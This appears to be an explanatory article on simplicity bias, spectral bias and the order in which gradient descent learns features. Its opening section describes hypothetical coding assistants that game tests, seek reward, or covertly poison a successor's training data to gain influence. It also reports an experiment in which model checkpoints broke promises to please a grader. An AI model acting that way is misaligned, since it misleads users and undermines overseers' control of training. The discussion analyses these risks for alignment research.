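# Early-learned features, simplicity bias and shortcut learning in gradient descent

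## How several motivations can earn the same training reward

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A procedure called gradient descent finds these numbers by making many small changes, each of which slightly improves the network's results on a set of examples. Networks trained this way learn some patterns much sooner than others, and the early patterns tend to be simple. Researchers call this preference for simple solutions simplicity bias. In a related failure called shortcut learning, a network relies on a pattern that is easy to find and gives the right answer in training, but gives wrong answers when conditions change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital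 had taken an X-ray rather than the signs of the disease.

Something similar may happen with an AI system's motivations. A system might score well in training because it follows its users' instructions, or because it aims for a high score. As long as both motivations lead to the same answers, we can't tell from the score which one the system has. If the order of learning affects which pattern an image classifier relies on, it may also affect which motivation a more capable system ends up with, provided that several can earn the same score.

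### Loss, reward and the training step

Training needs a number that measures success. When the right answer is known, this number is usually a loss, which is lower the closer the network's output is to that answer. For example, a language model learning to predict text has a high loss on a sentence if it gave a low probability to the words that came next.

Training starts from an initialisation, a set of starting values for the parameters, which developers usually draw at random. The gradient then gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

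$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Each step goes downhill based only on the slope at the network's current parameters, so gradient descent doesn't compare all possible networks to find the best one.

For many tasks there is no single right answer to compare with. In reinforcement learning the system tries something, and a scoring process, the grader, returns a reward. The simplest update, the policy gradient, makes the sampled actions more likely in proportion to how far their reward exceeds the average. Say a system makes four attempts at a task and three succeed, for rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75. The update strengthens the choices made in each successful attempt with a weight of 0.25, and weakens those made in the failed attempt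 with a weight of 0.75. If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the average and the task produces no update at all. (This will matter later.)

A feature is a property of the input that a network can compute and use to produce its output, such as "this image has a hospital's marker in the corner" or "this test expects a sorted list". The training distribution is the range of inputs in training and how often each kind occurs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes how features that predicted the answer in training may become irrelevant or misleading outside that distribution.

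### A coding assistant

Suppose that developers train a coding assistant by reinforcement learning. In each task a user asks for a piece of code, for instance a function that removes duplicate entries from a customer list and keeps the newest entry for each customer. The developers run ten tests on the result and give a reward of 1 if all ten pass, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also, for now, that every test is correct and that the assistant has no way to cheat. At least four motivations would lead it to write the right function:

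1. It does what the user asked.
2. It makes the tests pass.
3. It gets high reward, and in these tasks reward comes from passing tests.
4. It gains influence later. The assistant has some further goal, and it expects the developers to release a version that scores well and to retrain or discard one that does not.

The code is the same in all four cases, and so is the reward, on this task and on every other task in training.

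After the assistant's release, a user asks it for the same function, but the test in the user's project mistakenly expects the oldest entry for each customer. According to a note in the project folder, an automatic scorer will grade this session on brevity alone and ignore the tests. The assistant also has unmonitored access to the data that will train its successor. An assistant that aims to do what the user asked writes the correct function, lets the test fail and reports the mistake. One that aims to make tests pass writes a function that keeps the oldest entries, which gives the user bad data. A reward-seeker writes the shortest code the scorer will accept. An assistant that wants later influence may well write the correct function, because a satisfied user is unlikely to investigate, and then add examples to the successor's training data that favour its own goal.

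Højmark and colleagues staged a version of this contrived situation using checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A capable model might recognise a test from its prompt and act accordingly, so they changed the model's beliefs about its grader through further training instead. They trained one copy on synthetic documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time with the first set of documents and 9% with the second. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

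That is decent evidence that beliefs about the grader drove much of the late checkpoint's behaviour on this task, and that they came to do so during training. But as Højmark and colleagues stress, the evidence comes from a narrow set of coding environments. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for itself from one that pursues reward as a means to something else, because both follow the grader when one is present.

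The general name for this problem is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new examples from the training domain, and shows that these predictors can behave very differently once in use. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes a matching idea for goals, defining the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards given in training. It assumes that the agent learns a goal from this set and proves that the agent is then likely to avoid being shut down when a new situation offers the choice. But how likely this is depends on how the goals in the set are weighted, and that weighting must come from something other than the training rewards.

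### What a motivation is

Alex Mallen's (2025) *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a cognitive pattern that favours actions the model predicts will lead to a given outcome. A cognitive pattern is any computation in the model that influences its actions. This definition doesn't require a neural network to store its goal separately, which it may not do. The outcome can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening bracket, and a model can have many motivations that operate in different contexts. Ascribing a motivation to a model summarises how its outputs depend on its inputs, in a way that helps predict what it will do next.

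As Mallen acknowledges, the definition can fit any behaviour, because for each context one can posit a motivation to do exactly what the model did there. A list of motivations that fits the training record therefore explains nothing until it also correctly predicts what the model does in a new situation.

Mallen's model treats training as selection among cognitive patterns. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model's actions would differ without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind well-rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that earns reward. One can draw this as a chain of causes for the coding assistant. Its actions determine whether the tests pass, passing tests produces reward, reward produces influence after training, and that influence has further consequences in the world. A motivation can aim at any point on the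 chain. Three families come out as maximally selected, meaning that no other motivation would gain more influence from the same training:

- **Reward-seekers and their relatives** aim at reward, at influence after training for its own sake, or at something else that closely causes that influence. (Mallen calls the whole family fitness-seekers.)
- **Schemers** aim at something that influence would bring about, and so pursue good performance as a means.
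- **Mixtures of narrower drives** aim at several things that come earlier in the chain, with weights that happen to add up to the best-rewarded behaviour.

A drive to make tests pass belongs with the mixtures, since it is maximally selected on its own only because the invented assistant's reward is so simple. In Mallen's version of the example, a second AI model also scores the code, so a drive to pass tests would need to be paired with a drive to score well with that model. Mixtures are at a disadvantage when training introduces a new kind of task. A model that has no drive suited to the task but can work out what the grader rewards will earn more by acting on that knowledge, and training will strengthen this more general motivation. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case a few narrow drives would be enough. Which of these holds depends on how varied each developer's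 training tasks are.

None of the three families includes the motivation the developers wanted, which was to do what the user asked. That motivation earned as much reward as the others only because every test was correct. If 20 of 1,000 tasks had a mistaken test, an assistant faithful to its users would earn 980 and a reward-seeker would earn 1,000, so training would favor the reward-seeker.

### What could decide between them

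A difference in reward, like that gap of 20, is the most obvious factor that could determine which motivation results. Such a difference can arise without faulty tests. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training as a way to gain power. Carlsmith points out that a simpler goal might take up fewer parameters and leave more for the task, and that a schemer must spend some effort reasoning from its distant goal to the need for a good score. Either could produce a small difference in reward.

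When two motivations earn exactly the same reward, increasing the pressure for reward can't favour one over the other. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its training tasks. A model that collects gold things in general will do just as well. A new kind of task, such as one with a gold cupcake in it, would break the tie. For the coding assistant, the developers could add tasks with a mistaken test and have a careful grader reward the correct function anyway. That would penalise the drive to pass tests, but it may not affect a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues observe that a reward-seeker also earns full reward on the new tasks if it correctly anticipates what the grader will reward.

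Real training also stops before reward is maximal, so a difference in reward between two motivations may not affect which one the model ends up with. A policy gradient can only strengthen actions that the model has tried. Mallen notes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never happened to try them. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for the degree to which training tolerates behaviour that earns less than it could. With enough slack, training could still produce the faithful assistant that scores 980, and when two motivations earn nearly the same reward, other factors decide between them almost as much as they would in an exact tie.

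One candidate is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes training settle on one solution among those that fit the training data equally well. For example, a learning procedure has an inductive bias if it fits a straight line rather than a wild curve to dots that lie roughly on a line. This broad definition also covers effects of learning order, so it's useful to separate out the biases that depend on properties of the finished model, such as how few parameters its motivation takes up, and not on the path training took to reach it. If making the tests pass is the simplest of the four motivations by the relevant measure, then training would arrive at it from any initialisation and with the tasks in any order. Mallen groups this sort of consideration under implicit priors over motivations, and much of the argument about scheming depends on them.

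The order in which the model learned things could also determine which motivation it develops. If the model can read a test file early in training but represents nothing about graders or rewards, a drive to make tests pass develops first. By the time the model has a working idea of how the developers score it, nearly all its attempts pass, so their rewards barely differ from the average and the updates that might have built a reward-seeking drive are close to zero. If the model had instead learned about graders from its reading, before its first coding task, reward-seeking could have developed first, even with the same tasks and the same reward.

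Researchers call this dependence on the course of training "path dependence." In a smaller example from Mallen, a model that gets caught at some form of cheating a few times early on may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. He finds such effects somewhat plausible and concedes that where they are strong, his own model will not predict motivations well.

In principle, an experiment can separate the two. Researchers could train the assistant several times on the same tasks, with different initialisations and in different orders, and compare how the copies behave in situations where the motivations would produce different actions. If all the copies behave alike, that suggests the route through training didn't matter, but doesn't establish it, because a preference for simplicity may itself work through the order of learning. If networks reliably learn simple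 things first and tend to keep what they learn first, every run will end with the same motivation even though the order of learning caused it.

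## Spectral bias, or why smooth functions are learned first

When a network has to learn a function with both slow and rapid variation, gradient descent usually fits the slow variation first. This tendency, called spectral bias or the frequency principle, is the clearest case of networks learning simple things first. "Simple" here means slowly varying, and for some networks one can calculate before training how long each part of the function will take to learn.

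### Slow waves and fast waves

Suppose a network has to predict the outdoor temperature at any moment of a year. The temperature rises and falls once with the seasons and 365 times with day and night, so its graph is one broad hill covered in small ripples. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats over a given range, which is 1 for the seasonal wave and 365 for the daily one. A wave's amplitude is its height. Fourier analysis can break nearly any function that comes up in practice into waves of this kind. Smooth functions consist mostly of low-frequency waves, while sharp jumps and jitter require high-frequency ones.

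With spectral bias, the network would learn the seasonal temperature cycle long before the daily one. If training stopped early, it would predict about the same temperature for midnight as for noon.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) measured the order in which a network learns ten sine waves added together. They used frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on to 50, shifted each wave sideways by a random amount, and sampled the sum at 200 evenly spaced points. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units on those points for 80,000 steps. (A unit adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function.) Every 100 steps they checked how much of each wave had appeared in the network's output. The waves appeared in order of frequency, lowest first. The order was the same in a second version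 where the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so that the fastest contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the slowest.

*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared a network with the Jacobi method on Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics and engineering. The Jacobi method is a traditional procedure that, like training a network, starts from a rough answer and improves it repeatedly. The low-frequency errors disappeared first with the network, while the high-frequency errors disappeared first with the Jacobi method. This suggests that the order comes from something particular to networks rather than from step-by-step improvement in general.

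### Why each pattern of error shrinks at its own rate

When a training step changes the parameters to correct the output on one example, it also changes the output on others.

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output for input $x$ with parameters $\theta$. Close to the starting parameters $\theta_0$, a linear approximation holds:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

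Here $\nabla f$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each parameter. The output is linear in the parameters but can still be a complicated function of $x$.

Take the loss to be half the sum of the squared errors, and write $r_j = f(x_j) - y_j$ for the error on training example $j$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\sum_j r_j \nabla f(x_j)$. Putting this into the linear approximation gives the change in the output on example $i$:

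$$\Delta f(x_i) = -\eta\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

The number $K_{ij}$ measures how far a correction on example $j$ also moves the output on example $i$. These numbers are the values of a kernel, a function that assigns a number, often a kind of similarity, to each pair of inputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, it stops depending on the random starting parameters and stays constant throughout training.

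The targets $y$ don't change, so the errors change by the same amount as the outputs. Collecting all the errors in a list $r$ gives

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta K)\,r_t$$

where $I$ leaves a list unchanged. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors across the training examples that $K$ rescales without altering its shape, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which $K$ rescales it. Any set of errors is a sum of these patterns. If $c_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in the errors, each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda_i$, so that for small steps

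$$c_i(t) = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\,c_i(0) \approx e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,c_i(0)$$

Removing 99% of a pattern's error takes $t = \ln(100)/(\eta\lambda) \approx 4.6/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta = 0.1$, a pattern with eigenvalue 1 needs about 46 steps, and a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 needs about 4,600. At step 46, the slower pattern still has more than 95% of its error.

The formula gives the fraction of the error that remains, regardless of the error's initial size. A pattern can therefore account for most of the loss and still be learned slowly. This fits what Rahaman and colleagues saw when they gave the fast waves larger amplitudes.

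Nothing in the formula connects one pattern to another, either. A pattern with a large eigenvalue doesn't hold back one with a small eigenvalue, and every pattern with a positive eigenvalue reaches its target eventually. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, give the corresponding formula for new inputs. For a network whose outputs start near zero, the predictions approach

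$$\hat{y} = K_{\text{test}}K^{-1}y$$

where $K_{\text{test}}$ contains the kernel's values between the new inputs and the training inputs. This final answer depends only on the kernel and the training data. If training runs to the end, then, the order of learning doesn't decide which function the network computes, at least in this approximation. The kernel determines both. The order makes a difference only if training stops before the slow patterns have caught up.

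### Why smooth patterns have large eigenvalues

Suppose two training inputs are close together, with a kernel value of 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two. If the output is too high by the same amount on both, correcting either one also corrects most of the other, and this error pattern has an eigenvalue of 1.9. If the output is too high on one and too low by the same amount on the other, the two corrections nearly cancel, and the eigenvalue is only 0.1. The network therefore learns the shared part of the two target values 19 times faster than the difference between them. A smooth function gives neighbouring inputs similar values, so the network learns it faster than a rapidly varying function, which gives them different values.

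*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) works this out for inputs spread evenly around a circle. The kernel then depends only on the angle between two inputs, so multiplying the errors by $K$ blurs them in the same way at every point, and the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Blurring hardly changes a slow wave, but it nearly cancels a fast one by mixing its peaks with its troughs. The eigenvalues shrink in proportion to $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the frequency, so tripling the frequency should make a wave take about nine times as long to learn.

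They tested this by training networks on one frequency at a time and counting the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The theory predicts that this time grows as $k^2$. The measured exponent was 1.94 for a network with one hidden layer, 1.94 for one with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a ten-layer network in which some connections skip layers. For inputs on the surface of a sphere, the predicted growth is about $k^3$, and the measured exponents were 2.87 and 3.13. The agreement is good even for the deeper networks, which the derivation of the eigenvalues doesn't cover. They also trained a network on the sum of two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slower wave after 50 passes but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole function. That ratio is much larger than the factor of 12 that the square law predicts, so this example is better evidence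 for the order in which frequencies are learned than for the rate.

Smoothness alone does not make a pattern quick to learn. In many networks each unit also adds an adjustable constant to its sum. Basri and colleagues found that without these constants, a network with one hidden layer has an eigenvalue of zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards. Such a network could learn a wave of frequency 4 but not a smoother wave of frequency 3. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly defines spectral bias in terms of eigenvalues, with ordinary sine waves as one case.

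### Changing the order

If the eigenvalues set the order, then changing the kernel should change it. Tancik and colleagues did this by altering the inputs. They trained networks to store an image: the input is a pixel's position and the output is its colour. From the plain coordinates, a standard network produces a blurry picture, because its eigenvalues for fine detail are so small that it would take impractically long to learn. They therefore replaced each position $v$ with a list of Fourier features,

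$$\cos(2\pi b\cdot v),\ \sin(2\pi b\cdot v)$$

for many different values of $b$. A ripple that is rapid as a function of $v$ can be a slowly varying function of these new inputs, so the network learns it sooner. On a standard logarithmic measure of image fidelity, where higher is better, the score rose from 19.3 to 25.6 for photographs and from 18.4 to 30.5 for pictures of text.

Speeding up the learning of high frequencies can make a network less accurate between its training points. In a one-dimensional test with 32 training points, encodings with more high-frequency content always fitted those points faster, but the error between them was lowest at an intermediate setting. Tancik and colleagues also tried letting gradient descent adjust the values of $b$ along with the network's weights, but the values hardly moved and the results didn't improve. The range of detail that a network could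 learn quickly thus depended on how the developers set $b$ before training.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) derives a bias towards the principal modes of the dataset, roughly the directions in which the inputs vary most, for very deep networks in the linear approximation. It argues that spectral bias is not really about low frequencies. In a toy dataset whose input features concentrate around some frequency $\mu$, the network learns frequencies near $\mu$ before lower ones. On this account, the usual order, with the lowest frequencies first, is the special case where $\mu$ is zero.

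A network's architecture also affects the order in which it learns frequencies. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have adjustable curves on their connections in place of fixed activation functions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) surveys experiments in which they captured high-frequency signals within a few iterations and standard networks did not. Their eigenvalues are closer together, though training can become less stable. But according to *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the bias returns when successive inputs resemble one another, as they do in most records of prices or temperatures.

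The evidence on activation functions is mixed. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports a stronger spectral bias with smooth activation functions than with kinked ones. But *FreIE* (2025) found spectral bias in both linear and nonlinear time-series models, and changing the activation function did little to reduce it. These findings are compatible if the activation function is one of several influences on the eigenvalues and the data can outweigh it.

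### Images and text

Xu and colleagues use "frequency" for how sharply an image classifier's output changes as the pixel values change. A classifier has high frequencies in this sense if a tiny alteration to a picture can flip the label it assigns. "Frequency" can also mean how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture, so that an edge has a high frequency. Spectral bias concerns frequency in the first sense, so it doesn't imply that a network learns blurry outlines before fine textures.

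A full Fourier analysis of a function of images isn't feasible, because the number of possible waves grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Xu and colleagues instead replaced each image's label with an average over the labels of similar images. They treated this average as the low-frequency part and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They tested handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with networks that included VGG16, a large image classifier of the time. In every case the error in the low-frequency part fell faster.

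This order can protect a network from bad data. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the targets of a digit classifier as noise. A slow wave damaged performance on held-out images, but a fast wave hardly affected the best score the network reached, because the network learned the digits before the noise. Basri and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they randomly changed half the labels in a set of digits. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose at first, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels, so stopping training early would have kept the better classifier.

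But the smooth solution a network learns first can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues trained a network on the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs that are each 1 or −1. Flipping any one input flips the sign of the output, so the function has no smooth part. They showed the network 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. A sample that sparse contains low frequencies that the full function lacks, and the network fitted them. Its outputs over all 1,024 inputs then had the wrong amount of nearly every frequency.

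Whether a function counts as smooth also depends on how the data lie in the input space. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs along a flower-shaped curve and trained a network on waves that repeated up to 200 times around it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the fast waves. A function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along a curve that winds back and forth. Photographs may well occupy a similarly complicated region of the space of possible pixel values. If so, a label that seems to vary rapidly from photograph to photograph could still be easy to learn.

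Frequency is even harder to apply to text. Words don't lie on a natural scale, and a small edit can matter more than a large one: adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged. One could define frequency on the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into, but the model learns this conversion during training, so the measure would keep changing. There is evidence that language models learn some things in a regular order. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work by Saphra and Lopez in which representations of syntax emerged before those of meaning. That order may have a similar cause to spectral bias, but the finding doesn't establish this.

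### When the weights move

The derivation assumes that the parameters stay close to their initial values, which is called lazy training. The network then effectively keeps the features it had at initialization, and training only changes how much weight it gives to each. Jacot and colleagues point out that the kernel varies during training in networks of finite width. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the kernel account as explaining only certain situations, and Basri and colleagues leave open whether it is relevant to large practical systems.

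It also assumes small steps of plain gradient descent. Tancik and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, but mention that the approximation doesn't hold for it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found a difference between the two methods in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, where they trained image classifiers from starting weights of different overall sizes. With plain gradient descent on batches of 128 images and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the size of the starting weights, even though training accuracy was always over 99.5%. With Adam, the range was 4.3 percentage points. They didn't measure frequencies, but their results are a reason to doubt that calculations for very small steps apply to the way developers usually train.

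The order seems to hold in more settings than the formula does. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam and still saw the slow waves come first. They also offer an explanation that doesn't need a constant kernel. In the networks they studied, which had a kinked activation function, the size of the weights limits the amplitude of high-frequency waves, and gradient descent can increase the weights only gradually. To check this, they tracked the weights, which grew as the network fitted higher frequencies. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a smooth activation function, proving that in a network with one hidden layer and small enough weights, the lower of two unlearned frequencies almost always has the larger gradient.

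Neither argument gives learning times as exact as those from the kernel. Once the weights move far enough to change the kernel, its eigenvalues change too, and a pattern that was learned slowly at the start of training can be learned quickly later.

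## Learning features one at a time

In the kernel calculation, every pattern of error shrinks at a fixed rate from the first step. When a network's weights change a lot during training, its loss often stays almost flat, drops suddenly and goes flat again, and each drop comes when the network learns another feature. The simplest network that does this has two layers of weights and no activation function, and a formula gives its whole learning curve.

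### Why two layers learn in steps

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). Each unit in their network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single layer could compute the same function. But the output depends on the product of the two layers' weights, which changes how gradient descent learns that function.

Suppose the network receives the name of a living thing and has to list its properties. The data contain broad patterns, such as that animals move and plants have leaves, and narrow ones, such as that canaries are yellow and robins have red breasts. A singular value decomposition splits the relation between inputs and outputs into patterns like these, which are the features the network has to learn. Each feature pairs a combination of inputs with the combination of outputs it predicts, and its strength $s$ (the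 singular value) grows with the number of examples and properties involved.

For one feature, let $p$ be the weight that carries it into the hidden layer, between input and output, and $q$ the weight that carries it out. The network has then learned the feature to the extent $a = pq$, and is finished with it when $a = s$. With very small steps, gradient descent gives

$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s-a), \qquad \tau\frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s-a)$$

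where $\tau$ is one divided by the step size. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other, because changing $p$ does nothing to the output while $q$ is zero. If the two start equal they stay equal, so $p^2 = q^2 = a$, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = (p^2+q^2)(s-a) = 2a\,(s-a)$$

Moving everything that contains $a$ to one side and integrating from the starting value $a_0$ gives the time the feature takes to reach any level $a$, and solving that for $a$ gives the learning curve:

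$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{a\,(s-a_0)}{a_0\,(s-a)}, \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

The curve is S-shaped because the factor $a$ keeps it nearly flat at first and the factor $s-a$ flattens it at the end. If two features have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the strong one reaches 90% of its final value at $1.31\tau$. By then the weak one has reached only about 1.4% of its final value, and it doesn't get to 90% until about $4.55\tau$.

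A single layer of weights would learn both features of the same data at the same time. Its equation is $\tau\,da/dt = s-a$, so the gap to the target decays exponentially and both features reach 90% of their targets at $2.3\tau$. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes all the kernel's eigenvalues equal. The order in which the two-layer network learns features therefore comes entirely from the multiplication of weights. In this network, a feature's strength sets how fast it is learned, so a feature that accounts for more of the output is learned sooner. This differs from spectral bias, where making a pattern larger doesn't speed up its learning.

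The formula also assumes that the features start out using separate directions in the hidden layer, so they don't compete. Saxe and colleagues checked how much this matters on artificial data consisting of 32 items, each with 1,000 properties that they generated from a branching tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a network with a smooth activation function. They warn that the second result probably depends on the task.

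### Plateaus and saddle points

The loss for one feature is $\tfrac12(s-pq)^2$. At $p=q=0$ both weights have a gradient of zero, so a network that started exactly there would never learn. This point is a saddle point, not a minimum, because the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training that starts near a saddle point moves slowly because the gradient there is small.

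With the two features above, the network starts close to the saddle where it has learned nothing, and the loss is $\tfrac12(4^2+1^2) = 8.5$. The loss stays near 8.5 for a while, then drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong feature. The network is now close to a second saddle, where the strong feature is fully learned and the weak one is still almost zero. The loss stays near 0.5 until the weak feature has grown enough to lower it noticeably, then falls to zero. Researchers call this movement from one saddle to the next "saddle-to-saddle dynamics."

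In the linear network, every point where the gradient is zero is either a best solution or a saddle, so training can't settle permanently on a worse solution. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are features, the best solution keeps the strongest features and drops the rest. If it has enough units, the network eventually learns all the features, and the order in which it learned them doesn't affect the function it computes at the end of training.

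The stages separate more clearly when the starting weights are smaller. With $a_0 = 0.1$ instead of 0.001, the weak feature has reached 32% when the strong one reaches 90%. With $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, it has reached less than 0.01%. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) relates both kinds of learning to the size of the starting weights. Training approaches the lazy training that the kernel describes as the starting weights become very large, and it is thought to approach a series of jumps between saddles as they approach zero.

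### Nonlinear networks and attention

Kunin and colleagues give a procedure for predicting these jumps in networks with two layers, including many with an activation function. At the start all the hidden units are dormant, meaning that their weights are close to zero and they contribute almost nothing to the output. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant unit turns towards whatever input pattern best matches the remaining error. Its direction changes quickly and its size slowly, so the loss stays flat.
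2. The first unit to grow large enough becomes active. All the active units then adjust together to reduce the loss, which drops sharply. This leaves a new remaining error for the other dormant units to match.

The procedure reproduces the order, timing and size of the drops in several kinds of network. For example, small networks use waves to solve modular addition, which is addition on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Kunin and colleagues find that these networks learn the waves with the largest coefficients first, rather than those with the lowest frequencies. The evidence that the procedure matches gradient descent is mostly empirical. Kunin and colleagues prove it only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own separate chain of weights, and only as the starting weights approach zero.

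Other proofs cover nonlinear networks but give less detail. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) makes no assumptions about the structure of the data. It shows that while the weights are small, a simpler function approximates how the network learns. This function depends on the data but not on the number of units. The approximation is enough to prove a simplicity bias but not to identify which features the network learns.

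Language models use attention heads, components that look up relevant information elsewhere in the text. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear attention, a simplified version that leaves out the step that turns the lookup scores into proportions. Each training sequence contains example inputs with their answers, followed by one more input for the model to answer. A hidden linear rule, different for each sequence, produces the answers. The loss falls in steps, and at each step one head activates and learns the direction in which the inputs vary most, among those the model hasn't yet learned.

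The starting weights can matter more here than in the two-layer linear network, where their size affects the learning time only logarithmically. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) calculate that, under simplified starting conditions, a head activates after a time of about $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the inputs along its direction and $\varepsilon$ is the head's starting size. With variances of 1.2 and 1, the weaker direction is learned first if its head starts 1.5 times as large as the other. Two runs on the same data could therefore learn features of similar strength in different orders.

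It isn't clear how much of this carries over to full-size language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, points out that a sudden drop in the loss needn't come from a sudden change in any one component. In controlled experiments, many heads gradually developed the same ability to continue repeated sequences, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition. According to the review, the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and head specialisation is not yet fully established in realistic models.

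### Muon and parallel learning

The order of learning also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Muon is a recent optimiser that developers have adopted because it trains quickly; according to Dragutinović and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 is one of the models trained with it. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix $W$. It takes the gradient for that matrix, averaged over recent steps, and splits it into directions with a singular value decomposition, $G = USV^\top$. The diagonal matrix $S$ records how large the gradient is in each direction. Muon discards those sizes (approximately, to save computation) and moves equally far in every direction:

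$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top$$

In the two-weight model, $p$ and $q$ now both grow at a constant speed of 1 until $a$ reaches $s$. Starting from zero, this gives $a = t^2$ for every feature, so a feature of strength $s$ is complete at $t = \sqrt{s}$. At $t=1$, the feature of strength 1 is complete and the feature of strength 4 is a quarter of the way there; it finishes at $t=2$. Both features grow at the same rate, and the weak one finishes first because it has a smaller value to reach. Training also has no plateau, since Muon's steps don't shrink near a saddle. The proof covers two-layer linear networks and linear attention, for a simplified Muon that computes every gradient from the full dataset.

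To test the idea in a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, using either Muon or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. They added one bright pixel to each image, in a position that gave away the digit, so the network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. The SGD network relied on the shape alone for much longer than the Muon network did. When they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the trained SGD network more often followed the shape, and the trained Muon network more often followed the pixel. Both features could be recovered from each network's last hidden layer, so the difference was in how much each network relied on them.

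This result depended on the pixel's brightness. As it increased, SGD lost its advantage and Muon became the better choice. That fits the theory that SGD favours whichever feature is stronger, since a bright enough pixel is stronger than the shape. Learning one feature at a time therefore protects a network from a shortcut feature only when the core feature is stronger.

Parallel learning can also prevent a network from finding structure that several tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input codes into seven output formats, all through one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of code and format. The network also got the remaining combinations right when trained with SGD, but with the simplified Muon it fitted the training combinations perfectly and failed on the others, apparently because it had memorised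 each combination separately.

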